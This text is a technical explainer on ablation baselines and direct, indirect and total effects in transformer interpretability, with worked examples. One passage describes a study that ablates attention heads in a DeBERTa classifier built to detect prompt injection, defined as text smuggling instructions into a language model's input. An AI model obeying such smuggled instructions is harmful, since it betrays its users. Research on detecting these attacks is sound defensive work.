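| No replacement | 3.55 |
| Different names in the same positions | 2.45 |
| Same names, with the first two in the opposite order | −0.99 |

The heads' effect is therefore 1.10 by one comparison and 4.54 by the other. Random names make the name signal uninformative, while the opposite order reverses the position signal. These replacements came from individual sentences, but a mean averages such outputs, so it keeps what they have in common. If all the reference sentences had the names in the same order as the sentence under study, a mean baseline would leave the position signal largely intact.

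Different inputs often share position information. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* examines a tiny transformer that researchers compiled from a known program instead of training. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of earlier characters that are "x". One of its attention heads receives the input directly but uses only the position information. Replacing the values on this connection with those from another input has no effect, because the positions are the same in every input. Replacing them with zeros destroys the information, so the connection belongs to the mechanism under zero ablation but not under resample ablation. A separate mean for each position would also preserve the information, but a single mean over all positions would erase it.

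The paper concludes that the choice of ablation partly determines which task is being studied. It recommends zero ablation for finding how GPT-2 small decides to output a name, and mean ablation for finding how the model chooses between the names once it will output one. The second recommendation assumes that the mean is taken over sentences from the task. A mean over general text would remove much of what is specific to outputting a name, so it could also be used to find how the model decides to output one.

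Even the proportions of different inputs in the reference distribution change the measured effects. In the invented network from the previous section, component B copies component A and the output is $y = 2x + 3m + 4xm$. If A is 1 on the input under study and either 0 or 1 on each reference input, the baseline $\bar{x}$ is the fraction of reference inputs on which A is 1. With B at its clean-run value of 1, the TDE is $6(1 - \bar{x})$, and the TE is $9 - 5\bar{x} - 4\bar{x}^2$.

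| Reference inputs with A at 1 | Baseline $\bar{x}$ | TDE | TE | TDE as a share of TE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6 | 9 | 67% |
| A quarter | 0.25 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 60% |
| Half | 0.5 | 3 | 5.5 | 55% |
| Three quarters | 0.75 | 1.5 | 3 | 50% |

The network and the input are the same in every row. Changing the baseline from 0 to 0.5 halves the TDE and reduces the share of the effect that is direct. A TDE "relative to the mean" is therefore undefined until one names the reference distribution. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists both the replacement value and the reference distribution among the choices that researchers often leave implicit.

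### Averages that never occur

A component may never output its own mean. If it outputs $+1$ on half the reference inputs and $-1$ on the other half, its mean is 0, which it never outputs on those inputs. Mean ablation is then the same as zero ablation and has the same problem, since later parts of the network may never have received a zero from this component.

With vectors, the average can also be much smaller than any of the outputs that went into it. As an idealised case, let a head copy one of 100 equally common names by writing a vector of length 1, and let the vectors for different names be at right angles to one another. The mean contains each vector at one hundredth of its strength, so its length is

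$$\sqrt{100 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{100}\right)^2} = 0.1 .$$

On every real input, the head's output strongly encodes one person's name, so averaging its outputs leaves a weak signal for each of a hundred names. A later component that responds only to strong signals may treat this mean as containing no name.

Researchers disagree on how serious this is. *Beyond Importance* calls mean ablation the standard way to remove a component "without distributional shock", and says it answers this objection to zero ablation "by construction". *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) claims only that mean ablation is much less likely to disturb later components, because the ablated component still writes the information that the reference inputs share. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) calls it a partial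 solution that still puts the model into an unfamiliar state when the input is unusual.

Others prefer values the network has actually produced. Kramár and colleagues define a component's contribution by replacing its output with its output on another prompt, and note that this definition excludes mean ablation because the network may never produce the mean. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes resample ablation as probably the most principled choice, because some entries in a network's activations are occasionally very large, and a naturally occurring activation is more likely than an average to preserve such patterns.

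Replacing a component's output with its mean puts it in the middle of its usual range, which corrects the worst fault of zero ablation when that range is far from zero. But the network may never produce an output near the middle, as with the $\pm 1$ feature.

The danger is smaller for the TDE than for the TE. In an ordinary mean ablation, every later component processes the averaged vector and may respond to it in an unfamiliar way. To measure the TDE, the researcher holds the mediators at their clean-run values, so the averaged vector affects only the final readout. In a transformer, the readout consists of the last normalisation and the linear unembedding, and a linear map treats an average like any other vector. The danger remains in a network with a more complicated readout.

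### The output at the mean and the mean of the outputs

Averaging a component's activations before running the network can give a different result from averaging the network's outputs. Let $f(a)$ be the network's output when the component has the value $a$. Mean ablation compares the clean output with $f(\bar{x})$, the output at the mean activation. One can instead run the network with many sampled values of the component and average the outputs, which compares the clean output with $E[f(A)]$. *The Hydra Effect* stresses this distinction and notes that resample ablation needs an average over several samples to give meaningful results.

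Suppose $f(a) = a^2$ and $a$ is equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$. If the clean value is 1, mean ablation replaces it with the mean, 0, and gives an effect of $f(1) - f(0) = 1$. Resampling replaces it with either 1 or $-1$, and since both square to 1, the average effect is 0.

This network outputs 1 on every input, so the component's variation explains nothing about the output, and the resampling result reflects this. The mean ablation result reflects that the output would be lower if the component were inactive, but no input makes it inactive. If the output were $-a^2$, mean ablation would raise it, and the component would appear to lower the output.

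For a general readout, one can approximate the gap between the two methods by expanding $f$ around the mean. Let $A$ be the component's value on a random reference input, let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of $A$, and let $H$ be the Hessian of $f$ at $\bar{x}$, which is the matrix of its second derivatives. Then

$$f(A) \approx f(\bar{x}) + \nabla f(\bar{x}) \cdot (A - \bar{x}) + \tfrac{1}{2} (A - \bar{x})^\top H (A - \bar{x}) .$$

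Averaging over $A$ removes the middle term, because $A - \bar{x}$ averages to zero. The average of the last term is half the trace of $H\Sigma$, the sum of that matrix's diagonal entries. Therefore

$$E[f(A)] - f(\bar{x}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma) .$$

This gap is also the amount by which the effect from mean ablation exceeds the average effect from resampling. In the example, $H$ is 2 and $\Sigma$ is 1, which gives the gap of 1. The approximation is exact here because all derivatives of $a^2$ beyond the second are zero. In general, the gap grows with the curvature of the readout and the variability of the component.

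For a linear readout, all second and higher derivatives are zero, so the two methods give exactly the same answer. Mean ablation takes less compute, because once the mean is stored, it needs only one altered run for each input instead of one for each sampled value.

The readout function $f(a)$ depends on the effect being measured. For the TDE, it is $Y(a, M(x))$, with the mediators fixed. For the TE, it is $Y(a, M(a))$, which includes the curvature of everything downstream. To see the difference in the invented network, let A be 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its mean is 0.5 and its variance 0.25, and let its clean-run value again be 1.

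| Effect | Output as a function of A's value $a$ | Relative to the mean activation | Averaged over resampled values |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDE | $6a + 3$ | 3 | 3 |
| TE | $5a + 4a^2$ | 5.5 | 4.5 |

The direct path is linear once B is fixed, so the two methods agree on the TDE. The function for the TE has a second derivative of 8, so the formula gives a gap of $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 8 \times 0.25 = 1$, the difference between 5.5 and 4.5. The squared term comes from the interaction between A and B, which an ordinary ablation changes together.

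### Averaging one part while the rest stays fixed

Fixing B avoids the curvature but creates a mixed state that real inputs may never produce. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* distinguishes two ways that replacing a component's value can damage a model's performance. The replacement can delete information the model was using, and it can insert misleading information, which the paper calls *spoofing*. In one form of spoofing, the inserted value conflicts with the other components' information about the input, and the model enters a state it never encountered in training.

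Ordinary mean ablation can already cause this conflict, because earlier components and those in the same layer still carry information about the original input. The TDE adds to the conflict by design, because later components also carry that information.

Problems can arise when one component partly cancels another. Suppose A adds a positive number $a$ to the final score, and a later component B takes this number as input and adds $-0.9a$, so the score is always $0.1a$. Let $a$ be 10 on the input under study and 4 on average. The clean score is $10 - 9 = 1$. If we set $a$ to 4 and recompute B, the score is $4 - 3.6 = 0.4$, so the TE is 0.6. If we instead hold B at $-9$, the score is $4 - 9 = -5$, so the TDE is 6.

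The network never gives a negative score, yet the TDE compares the clean run with a score of $-5$. The TDE of 6 correctly measures A's own addition to the sum, since A added 6 more than usual. But the network's output did not depend on A to that extent, because if A had added only its usual amount, B would have removed nine tenths of the difference.

Trained language models can show the same pattern. Kramár and colleagues found that the direct effects of two feed-forward nodes were 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, which they take as evidence that direct and indirect effects were cancelling. They replaced the nodes' outputs with values from other prompts, not with means. Ratios this high are not typical. The median among nodes with any direct effect was 0.77, and they chose these two nodes because a fast approximation had badly underestimated their importance.

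### Means from small samples

The formulas above use the true mean of the reference distribution, but in practice researchers estimate it from a finite sample. If the $n$ inputs are independent draws, the covariance of the estimate is $\Sigma/n$. For a linear readout with weights $w$, the resulting error in the TDE has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{w^\top \Sigma w}{n}} .$$

The standard error of a mean estimated from seven inputs is 38% of the standard deviation of the component's contribution across inputs. With 100 inputs, it is 10%. If the weights are the same for every input being explained, explaining more inputs does not reduce this error, because every comparison uses the same stored mean.

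When the readout is curved, estimating the mean from $n$ reference inputs also adds a systematic error. The expected output at the estimated mean differs from the output at the true mean by about $\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)/2n$, which shrinks as $n$ grows. With one reference input, this error is the full gap between mean ablation and resampling, because the estimated mean is then a resampled value. In the $a^2$ example, the expected effect is $1 - 1/n$, which is 0 for one reference input and about 0.86 for seven.

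According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Wang and colleagues computed their means from around seven sentences per template. When the paper repeated their test of the 26 heads with more sentences in the mean, the model retained a steadily larger share of the logit difference. This is probably because an average over seven sentences still contains traces of the names in them, each at about a seventh of its usual strength, and these traces can interfere with the heads that remain. The test also replaces many heads at once, so the errors in their means can accumulate.

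A different error arises if the input under study is one of the $n$ reference inputs. Its output then pulls the mean towards the clean value, which shrinks the difference $h(x) - \bar{x}$ to $(n-1)/n$ of what it would be with the mean of the other inputs. With seven inputs and a linear readout, the TDE is one seventh too small. Leaving the input out of the mean removes this error. To check for the other errors, a researcher can compute two means from separate halves of the reference sample and compare the effects they give.

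## Direct effects on a transformer's output

A transformer's readout is nearly linear, so a researcher can compute the total direct effect (TDE) of every component from one clean run and stored means. The only complication is the final normalisation, which divides the whole residual stream by a number that depends on all its parts.

### The logit difference as a sum

Let $a_i$ be the output of component $i$ at the position where the model makes its prediction, which is the final "to" in the running example. If we count the token and position vectors as one more component, the final residual stream is $r = \sum_i a_i$.

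GPT-2 then applies layer normalisation, or LayerNorm. This step subtracts the average entry $\mu$ from each of the stream's $d$ entries and divides the result by

$$\sigma(r) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} (r_k - \mu)^2 + \epsilon} ,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. It then multiplies each entry by a learned factor, listed in a vector $\gamma$, and adds a learned constant. Let $u$ be the unembedding weights for "Mary" minus those for "John". Multiply $u$ by $\gamma$ entry by entry, subtract the average entry of the result from each entry, and call the outcome $g$. (Centring the weights in this way gives the same product as centring the stream.) The logit difference is then

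$$\frac{g \cdot r}{\sigma(r)} + c = \sum_i w \cdot a_i + c , \qquad w = \frac{g}{\sigma(r)} ,$$

where $c$ collects the fixed terms that do not depend on the input. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which skips the centring and divides by the root mean square of the entries. The formula keeps its form, with an uncentred $g$ and a different divisor.

Now freeze $\sigma(r)$ at its clean-run value, so that $w$ is a fixed vector for this input and this pair of tokens. If we replace $a_i$ with its mean $\bar{a}_i$ and leave every other term alone, all the other terms cancel:

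$$\text{TDE}_i = w \cdot a_i - w \cdot \bar{a}_i = w \cdot (a_i - \bar{a}_i) .$$

This sum includes only outputs at the prediction position. A head's output at "Mary" or at the second "John" can affect the prediction only if a later head moves that information to "to", so its TDE on the logits at "to" is exactly zero. A head that detects the repeated name at an earlier position may therefore be indispensable even though its TDE is zero.

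The uncentred term $w \cdot a_i$ is the component's *direct logit attribution*. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trace the method to Elhage and colleagues and distinguish it from the logit lens. The logit lens applies the unembedding to the whole stream after each layer, whereas direct logit attribution splits the final sum by component. Direct logit attribution is the TDE relative to a baseline of zero. It equals the TDE relative to the mean plus $w \cdot \bar{a}_i$, the component's average contribution to this logit difference.

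*Direct logit attribution* (Wendler, 2024) leaves out the normalisation and splits the logits into the unembedded output of a head, which it calls the "direct" effect, and the unembedded result of the computation after the head, which it calls the "indirect" effect. The first label is accurate if the baseline is zero. The second term is not an indirect effect in the causal sense, because it includes what the later layers would have written if the head had produced its baseline output. Subtracting that amount would give the indirect effect.

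### The procedure

1. Store each component's mean output $\bar{a}_i$ at the prediction position over the reference distribution.
2. Run the network once on the input under study, and store every $a_i$ and the scale $\sigma(r)$.
3. Choose the two tokens to compare and compute $w$.
4. Check that $\sum_i w \cdot a_i + c$ reproduces the logit difference from the clean run. A mismatch usually means that a term is missing, such as a bias vector that an attention layer adds on behalf of all its heads.
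5. Compute $w \cdot (a_i - \bar{a}_i)$ for each component.

For GPT-2 small, the last step takes 157 dot products: 144 for the heads, 12 for the feed-forward layers and one for the starting vectors. The bias vectors need none because they equal their means. A neuron's output is a fixed vector $v$ multiplied by its activation $z$, so its effect is $(z - \bar{z})\, w \cdot v$. The effect of a feed-forward layer is the sum of its neurons' effects.

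As an example, take an invented model with three components and no constant term.

| Component | This input, $w \cdot a_i$ | Mean, $w \cdot \bar{a}_i$ | TDE relative to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Second | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Third | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Sum | 3.5 | 2.6 | 0.9 |

Direct logit attribution ranks the first component highest by a wide margin. Relative to the mean, the second component ranks highest, because most of the first component's 3.0 is also present on an average input. The right-hand column sums to 0.9, the difference between this output and the average one. Direct logit attribution decomposes the whole output of 3.5, including the part that isn't specific to this input.

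The value 2.6 is the dot product of the average residual stream with this input's $w$. It equals the model's average logit difference over the reference inputs only if $w$ is the same for all of them, and in the name task $w$ varies between inputs.

In that task, subtracting the mean leaves the score almost unchanged for a head that copies whichever name is correct, because its mean favours no particular name. The subtraction removes the entire score for a head that favours "Mary" over "John" in every sentence, perhaps because "Mary" is more common in the training text.

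*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) measures how much each component raises one token's logit above the average logit over the whole vocabulary. Subtracting this average is sensible for a single token, because adding the same amount to all logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. But the scores are still relative to a zero baseline, because the average is over tokens rather than inputs. If a component favours "Mary" on every input, its score still includes that constant effect in full. The vocabulary average cancels in a logit difference.

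### Freezing or recomputing the scale

The scale $\sigma(r)$ depends on the component and affects the output, so it is a mediator by the definition used so far. Freezing it keeps it at its clean-run value, like the other mediators. One can instead treat the normalisation as part of the readout and recompute the scale from the altered stream. Both versions are total direct effects, but they hold different sets of mediators fixed, so a study should state which one it uses.

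Recomputing is cheap, because the altered stream is just $r - (a_i - \bar{a}_i)$. Write $D$ for the clean logit difference without the constant $c$, $t_i$ for the frozen effect $w \cdot (a_i - \bar{a}_i)$, and $\sigma_i$ for the scale of the altered stream. The recomputed effect is

$$D - \frac{\sigma(r)}{\sigma_i}\,(D - t_i) .$$

If the scale does not change, this is $t_i$. If it does, the other components' contributions are rescaled too. In the three-component example, suppose replacing the first component with its mean shrinks the scale by 2%. The new output is $3.0 / 0.98 = 3.06$, so the effect is 0.44 instead of 0.5. For a component with a frozen effect of only 0.05, the same shrinkage gives $3.5 - 3.45/0.98 = -0.02$, so the effect changes sign. The size of the correction depends mostly on the size of the rest of the output, so small effects in confident predictions are the least reliable.

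A 2% change in the scale would be large for a single head. If a component's departure from its mean is at right angles to the rest of the stream and makes up a share $f$ of the stream's squared length, removing it shrinks the scale by a fraction of about $f/2$, so removing a 1% share shrinks it by about 0.5%. Whole feed-forward layers and the starting vectors can account for much larger shares.

Recomputing also brings back an interaction between the component and its mediators. Suppose a residual stream has two entries, the normalisation divides the stream by its Euclidean length, and the readout multiplies the first normalised entry by 10. Component A writes to the first entry, where its clean-run value is 3 and its mean is 1. Component B adds 1 to A's output and writes the result to the second entry, which the readout ignores.

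| A | B | Length of the stream | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 5.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 4 | 4.12 | 2.43 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.61 | 8.32 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.24 | 4.47 |

With the scale frozen at 5 in all four cases, lowering A from 3 to 1 costs $10 \times 2/5 = 4$ whatever B does, so the TDE and the pure direct effect (PDE) are both 4. With the scale recomputed, the TDE is $6.00 - 2.43 = 3.57$ and the PDE is $8.32 - 4.47 = 3.85$. B never writes anything the readout uses, yet it lengthens the stream and so dilutes what A wrote. (The agreement under freezing requires a single frozen value throughout. A researcher who counts the scale as a mediator and applies the definition of the PDE literally would take it from the ablated run, which gives $10 \times 2/2.24 = 8.94$.)

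For the same reason, the separate effects don't add up to the joint effect. With the scale recomputed, replacing B alone with its mean of 2 changes the output from 6.00 to 8.32, so B's effect is −2.32. The effects of A and B add up to 1.25, but replacing both at once lowers the output by 1.53. Each separate effect is measured by changing one component of the clean stream, and the scale changes differently when several components change together.

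With the scale frozen, the effects are 4 for A and 0 for B, and they sum exactly to the gap between 6 and 2. However, no run of the network gives an output of 2. That value is the average stream divided by the length of this input's stream, whereas the network would divide the average stream by the average stream's own length and output 4.47. The frozen scale will often give the output that is smaller in magnitude, because averaging cancels much of what varies between inputs and leaves a shorter stream than usual.

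A third option is to replace the normalisation with its first-order approximation around the clean stream, which Wendler remarks is a good one. This includes the change in scale to first order, and its effects do add up. With a zero baseline, however, the approximate contributions of all the components, starting vectors included, must total zero, because doubling the stream leaves the normalised vector unchanged (apart from $\epsilon$). That makes them hard to read as shares of a logit difference of, for example, 3.5.

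For most purposes it makes sense to freeze the scale, since that gives an exact sum, and to recompute it as a check on the components that matter to the conclusion. Chen and colleagues freeze it at its clean-run value. Other studies leave out normalisation. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026), for example, study a classifier that detects prompt injection, meaning text that smuggles instructions into a language model's input. They project each attention head's output onto the difference between the "injection" and "benign" logits, without accounting for normalisation. The classifier is a twelve-layer DeBERTa model, and models of this family normalise the running sum after every attention and feed-forward layer, so the final state is not a plain sum of the heads' outputs. Freezing the scale of every normalisation along the way would restore the sum.

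Bouger and colleagues then ablated the six heads with the dominant projections on correctly detected attacks. On a test set of 30,000 prompts, a third of them attacks, the classifier detected 161 fewer attacks and classified 32 more benign prompts correctly. More surprisingly, when they chose the six heads by their projections on correctly classified benign prompts, the classifier detected 273 fewer attacks and classified 47 more benign prompts correctly. The projections therefore identified heads that matter somewhat, but did not reliably predict which class ablation would harm. The paper suggests that other parts of the network compensate, as later layers did in the language models that Rushing (2024) tested. The missing normalisation and the zero baseline may also contribute, because a head's constant output counts towards its projection.

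### Successor heads and effects on the loss

The exact sum holds for logits and logit differences. Probabilities and losses are nonlinear functions of the logits, so direct effects on them interact even when the scale is frozen. The usual loss for a language model is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the actual next token. To find a component's direct effect on this loss, one alters the final stream, computes the logits for the whole vocabulary, and compares the new loss with the old.

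Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) measured effects of this kind in their paper *Successor Heads*. A successor head maps a token to the next one in a natural order, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday" or one number to the next. They studied head 0 of layer 12 in Pythia-1.4B, an open language model, using 128 passages of 512 tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text. How much of the head's reduction in loss came from succession, rather than other behaviour, depended on which effect they measured.

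| Measurement | Effect | Succession's share of the loss reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, with mean ablation | TDE relative to the mean | 38.2% |
| Direct, with resampling | TDE relative to other inputs | 33% |
| Everything downstream recomputed, with mean ablation | Total effect (TE) relative to the mean | 27% |
| Indirect, with mean ablation | Indirect effect relative to the mean | 6.5% |

The percentages are shares of different totals, so the direct and indirect shares need not add up to the share for the total effect. The pattern suggests that the head performs succession mainly by writing straight to the output, and that what it passes to later layers mostly serves other purposes. The 27% figure alone understates how specialised the head's direct path is.

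The gap between 38.2% and 33% may come from the curvature of the loss, since mean ablation and resampling give the same result for a linear readout. The loss is convex in the logits, so with the scale frozen, a head will look at least as useful under resampling as under mean ablation. Any extra usefulness can fall on tokens where the head performs succession or on other tokens, which shifts the shares. Chance differences between the sampled outputs could also shift them.

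The paper also shows how easily the direct and indirect procedures are confused. Its appendix measures the direct effect by subtracting the head's output from the final residual stream and adding the head's mean, which is the mean-centred form of direct logit attribution carried through to the loss. For the indirect effect, the later layers receive the mean while the head's original output stays in the final sum. In the December 2023 version, the main text describes "direct effect mean ablation" the way the appendix describes the indirect effect, so a reader who followed the main text would measure the quantity for which the appendix gives 6.5%, not 38.2%.

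The mistake is probably in the wording, not the calculation, since 38.2% is close to the 33% from the other direct measurement and far from 6.5%. The appendix does not state whether the scale of the final normalisation was frozen, a choice that could also shift the numbers a little.

In work they describe as informal and preliminary, Ameisen and Batson (2024, *Circuits Updates*) repeated the search for successor heads in an 18-layer model. They first scored each head from its weights. They gave the head fixed vectors for numbers, letters, days and months, applied the unembedding to the output it would produce for each, and counted how often the highest-scoring item was the correct successor. The best head was right for about 80% of the items and the second-best for about 60%. This score concerns the direct path, but it is not a TDE on any input because it ignores whether the head attends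 to the right token and how strongly it writes.

Ameisen and Batson then replaced each head's output with its mean on sequences such as "1 2 3 4 5" and measured the change in the logit of the correct next item. This is an ordinary ablation, so it measures a total effect. The three heads that scored highest by weights, in layers 10, 11 and 13, ranked first, third and fifth. The second and fourth heads, in layers 3 and 5, had low scores by weights. Ameisen and Batson suggest that these two heads supply information to the later successor heads or to feed-forward layers. If so, a ranking by TDE would correctly leave them out, because their contribution is indirect.

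The heads that matter, and even the kind of head, may differ between tasks and models. In a later study, Xu (2026) used one procedure to select and ablate heads on four tasks, including successor sequences, in three models with about a billion active parameters each. No two of the twelve combinations of task and model had the same main cause at a comparable effect size.

### Heads and neurons in a Sudoku solver

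Kniazev and Fijalkow used both direct logit attribution and mean ablation on the same model, which makes it a good example for distinguishing the effects the two methods measure. They trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step solutions to Sudoku puzzles. Each of its 729 main tokens stands for one digit in one cell, and the model fills in 98.4% of cells correctly.

Many heads in the middle layers attend mostly to one row, column or box, or to a group of three. The researchers multiplied the outputs of these heads by the unembedding and averaged the results over 6,400 puzzles. One head reads three neighbouring columns. For every cell in these columns, it lowers the logits of digits already in the cell's column, in line with the rule against repeats, and raises the logits of digits that are absent.

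These averages are TDEs relative to zero, which makes the finding more informative here than a mean baseline would. If the scale varies little, a head's effects relative to its mean sum to about zero over the reference puzzles. A head that lowered the logit when the digit was present would therefore seem to raise it when the digit was absent, even if it wrote nothing in that case. The difference between the two cases is the same under either baseline, because the mean baseline subtracts the same constant from both.

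Kniazev and Fijalkow then replaced the outputs of three heads with their means over 1,280 other puzzles and measured the logits of illegal placements, where the digit is already in the row, column or box.

| Head | Region it attends to | Change inside the region | Change in a comparable region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, head 6 | Columns 4–6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| Layer 5, head 8 | Rows 7–9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
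| Layer 6, head 3 | Middle box | +0.94 | −0.11 |

The description gives no indication that later layers were held fixed, so these numbers are total effects with the sign reversed (the ablated logit minus the clean one). They include the responses of the two to four layers that follow each head. They confirm that each head suppresses illegal moves in its own region, but they do not measure how much of the suppression is direct.

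The last feed-forward layer is a simpler case because no component follows it, so a neuron's total effect there equals its TDE with a recomputed scale. The layer contains 91 neurons that each become active when exactly one digit remains possible for a particular cell. On 1,000 boards with two such cells, the researchers took the cell the model was about to fill and replaced the activations of its neuron or neurons with their means. The correct placement's logit fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, while the logit of the correct placement in the other cell rose by 0.66.

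The researchers also report a direct contribution of 3.00 per active neuron. They calculated it from the neuron's output weights, apparently without multiplying by its activation on a given board. If so, 3.00 is the effect of one unit of activation, and a neuron with an activation almost 4 above its mean would account for the whole 11.4. That is plausible, since they selected neurons whose average activation was at least 3 higher when one candidate remained than when any other number did. Ten of the 81 cells also have two neurons each.

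The rise of 0.66 in the other cell may come from the normalisation. Judging by their weights, the neurons hardly affect other empty cells, with an average contribution of −0.02. But removing a large vector from the residual stream shrinks the normalisation scale, which magnifies every remaining logit. For a logit near 17, which is typical of the model's top prediction in another of the paper's experiments, shrinking the scale by about 4% would be enough to produce the rise. Freezing the scale would test this explanation.

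These neurons also show how much a TDE depends on the chosen output. Each neuron raises the logits of all nine digits in its cell by almost the same amount, so its effect on the logit difference between the correct digit and a wrong digit *in the same cell* is close to zero. For the difference between the correct placements in the two cells, the ablation results give an effect of $11.4 + 0.66 \approx 12.1$. The neuron determines which cell the model fills next but does not help it choose the digit, which the earlier layers have nearly always settled by then.

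### Direct effects between internal parts

The quantity being explained can also be the input to a later component instead of a logit. Suppose a neuron in a later layer takes the dot product of the normalised residual stream with its weights $v$ before applying its activation function. The residual stream is a sum here too, so with that layer's normalisation scale frozen, an earlier component's direct effect on the neuron's input is again $w \cdot (a_i - \bar{a}_i)$, where $w$ now comes from $v$ instead of the unembedding.

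Attention is harder to analyze because a head's score for a pair of positions is the dot product of a query vector from one and a key vector from the other. If the query stays fixed, the score is a sum of contributions from the components that wrote to the key's position. If an earlier component affects both vectors, changing both at once adds the product of the two changes to the score. Interactions of this kind make the TDE differ from the PDE.

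The basic version of UNPACK, a method by Chen and colleagues, holds the query fixed to trace credit for a prediction backwards through the layers from one forward pass. In GPT-2 small, it recovered all three connections between groups of heads that Wang and colleagues had described for the name task. The results agree with earlier intervention experiments, but the credit is relative to zero, not to a mean.

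Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split each weight matrix of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into pieces, each of which reads one direction of its input and writes one direction of its output. They train the pieces so that the model needs only a small fraction of them on any input. To see how the pieces produce a prediction, they draw graphs of the influence between them, using gradient-based attributions.

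A gradient measures how fast one quantity changes with another, and by default it sums the contributions of all paths between them. To isolate the direct path, researchers stop the gradient at the components in between. In the three-node network from the first section, B outputs twice A and the final node adds A and B, so the full gradient of the output with respect to A is 3. If the gradient is stopped at B, it is 1. A's clean-run value is 5 and its mean is 3. Multiplying each gradient by the difference of 2 gives A's total effect, 6, and its TDE, 2. Multiplying by A's value of 5 instead would give the effects relative to zero.

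The match is exact because this network is linear. When the target is a neuron's activation, the gradient describes only the effect of small changes. Suppose a neuron outputs zero when its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged, and its input is −0.5 in the clean run. The gradient is zero, and so is every attribution to the earlier components. If replacing one of them with its mean raised the input to 1, the neuron would output 1 instead of 0, so the component's true direct effect on it would be −1.

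## When later layers respond to the removal

The total direct effect (TDE) holds every later component at its clean-run value, so it excludes any effect a component has through later ones. For some components, this excludes nearly all of their effect. Suppose component A writes 3 to the residual stream in a direction that the unembedding maps to zero, and component B reads this number and adds it to the logit of "Mary". If a researcher replaces A's output with its mean of 0 and holds B fixed, the logit does not change, so A's TDE is 0. If B is recomputed, the logit falls by 3, so A's total effect (TE) is 3.

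*The Hydra Effect* reports that ablating the early layers of Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer DeepMind language model, had large total effects, although these layers had almost no direct effect. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, Keng and Sun (2026) split Llama 3.1 8B's answers about medical terms into direct contributions from each component, and note that these figures omit a component's influence through later layers.

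Conversely, a late component can have a large TDE, yet the output may hardly change when a researcher removes the component and lets the rest of the network respond.

### Self-repair as a negative indirect effect

When the TDE is positive, self-repair appears as a negative pure indirect effect (PIE), which is the TE minus the TDE. A positive PIE means that removing the component also made later components less helpful.

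In an example from *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024), an attention head directly raises the logit of the correct next token by 0.5, but ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2. The paper defines self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's own direct effect, so self-repair here is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. The TE is 0.2, the TDE is 0.5 and the PIE is −0.3.

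The 0.5 is a direct effect relative to zero. Rushing and Nanda can use it because they replace the head's output with its output on unrelated text, which usually has a direct effect near zero on the token in question. If the head's average output raised this logit by 0.1, its TDE relative to the mean would be 0.4, and the same fall of 0.2 would mean a self-repair of 0.2.

The PIE is a net figure. If one later component loses 0.4 because it depended on the head and another gains 0.4, the PIE is zero even though both responded.

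A negative PIE can also come from two different mechanisms. *The Hydra Effect* illustrates them with two toy networks, in which a later component B either cancels A's contribution (erasure) or stands in for A when A is missing (backup). The numbers below assume that A is 5 in the clean run and the baseline is 0.

| | Erasure | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| B's contribution in the clean run | −5 | 0 |
| Output in the clean run | 0 | 5 |
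| B's contribution after A's removal | 0 | 5 |
| Output after A's removal | 0 | 5 |
| TDE of A | 5 | 5 |
| TE of A | 0 | 0 |
| PIE of A | −5 | −5 |

All three effects are the same in both networks, but the networks work differently. In the erasure network, B had already cancelled A's contribution before any intervention, so it never affected the output. In the backup network, A produced the output, and B would have produced it if A had been removed. To tell the networks apart, one has to look at B's contribution in the clean run.

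### The Hydra effect

*The Hydra Effect* tested Chinchilla 7B on 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a dataset of factual statements such as which sport a named athlete plays. The researchers ablated one attention or feed-forward layer at a time, replacing its output with outputs from other prompts, and measured the effect on the logit of the model's preferred token. They expected an ablation to do at least as much damage as the layer's direct effect, since it might also break later layers, but for most prompts and layers it did less.

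To find out why, they recorded the direct effect of every later layer before and after each ablation. They call the sum of the changes the *compensatory effect*. With the normalisation scale frozen, this is the PIE with its sign reversed.

Compensation was strongest at middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. It was also fairly regular. When the researchers ablated attention layer 23, the layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the compensatory effect across prompts. However, regressing the compensatory effect on the direct effect gave a slope below one at every layer past the thirteenth, so compensation was incomplete on average.

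Later layers seem to have compensated for the ablation in two ways. In the paper's examples, ablating one attention layer made a later one, layer 20, contribute more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The paper named the effect after the mythical Hydra, which grew new heads when someone cut one off. Late feed-forward layers lowered the preferred token's logit in the clean run, and lowered it less after the ablation. Attention supplied more of the compensation when the ablated layer was early. When layer 23 was ablated, almost all of it came from the feed-forward layers.

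### Causes of self-repair in individual heads

Rushing and Nanda looked for the same effect by ablating single heads instead of whole layers, and they used general text instead of factual prompts. They found self-repair in many later heads of Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models. The amount varied so much between heads and between tokens that they doubted a single mechanism could explain it. On some tokens, the repair exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

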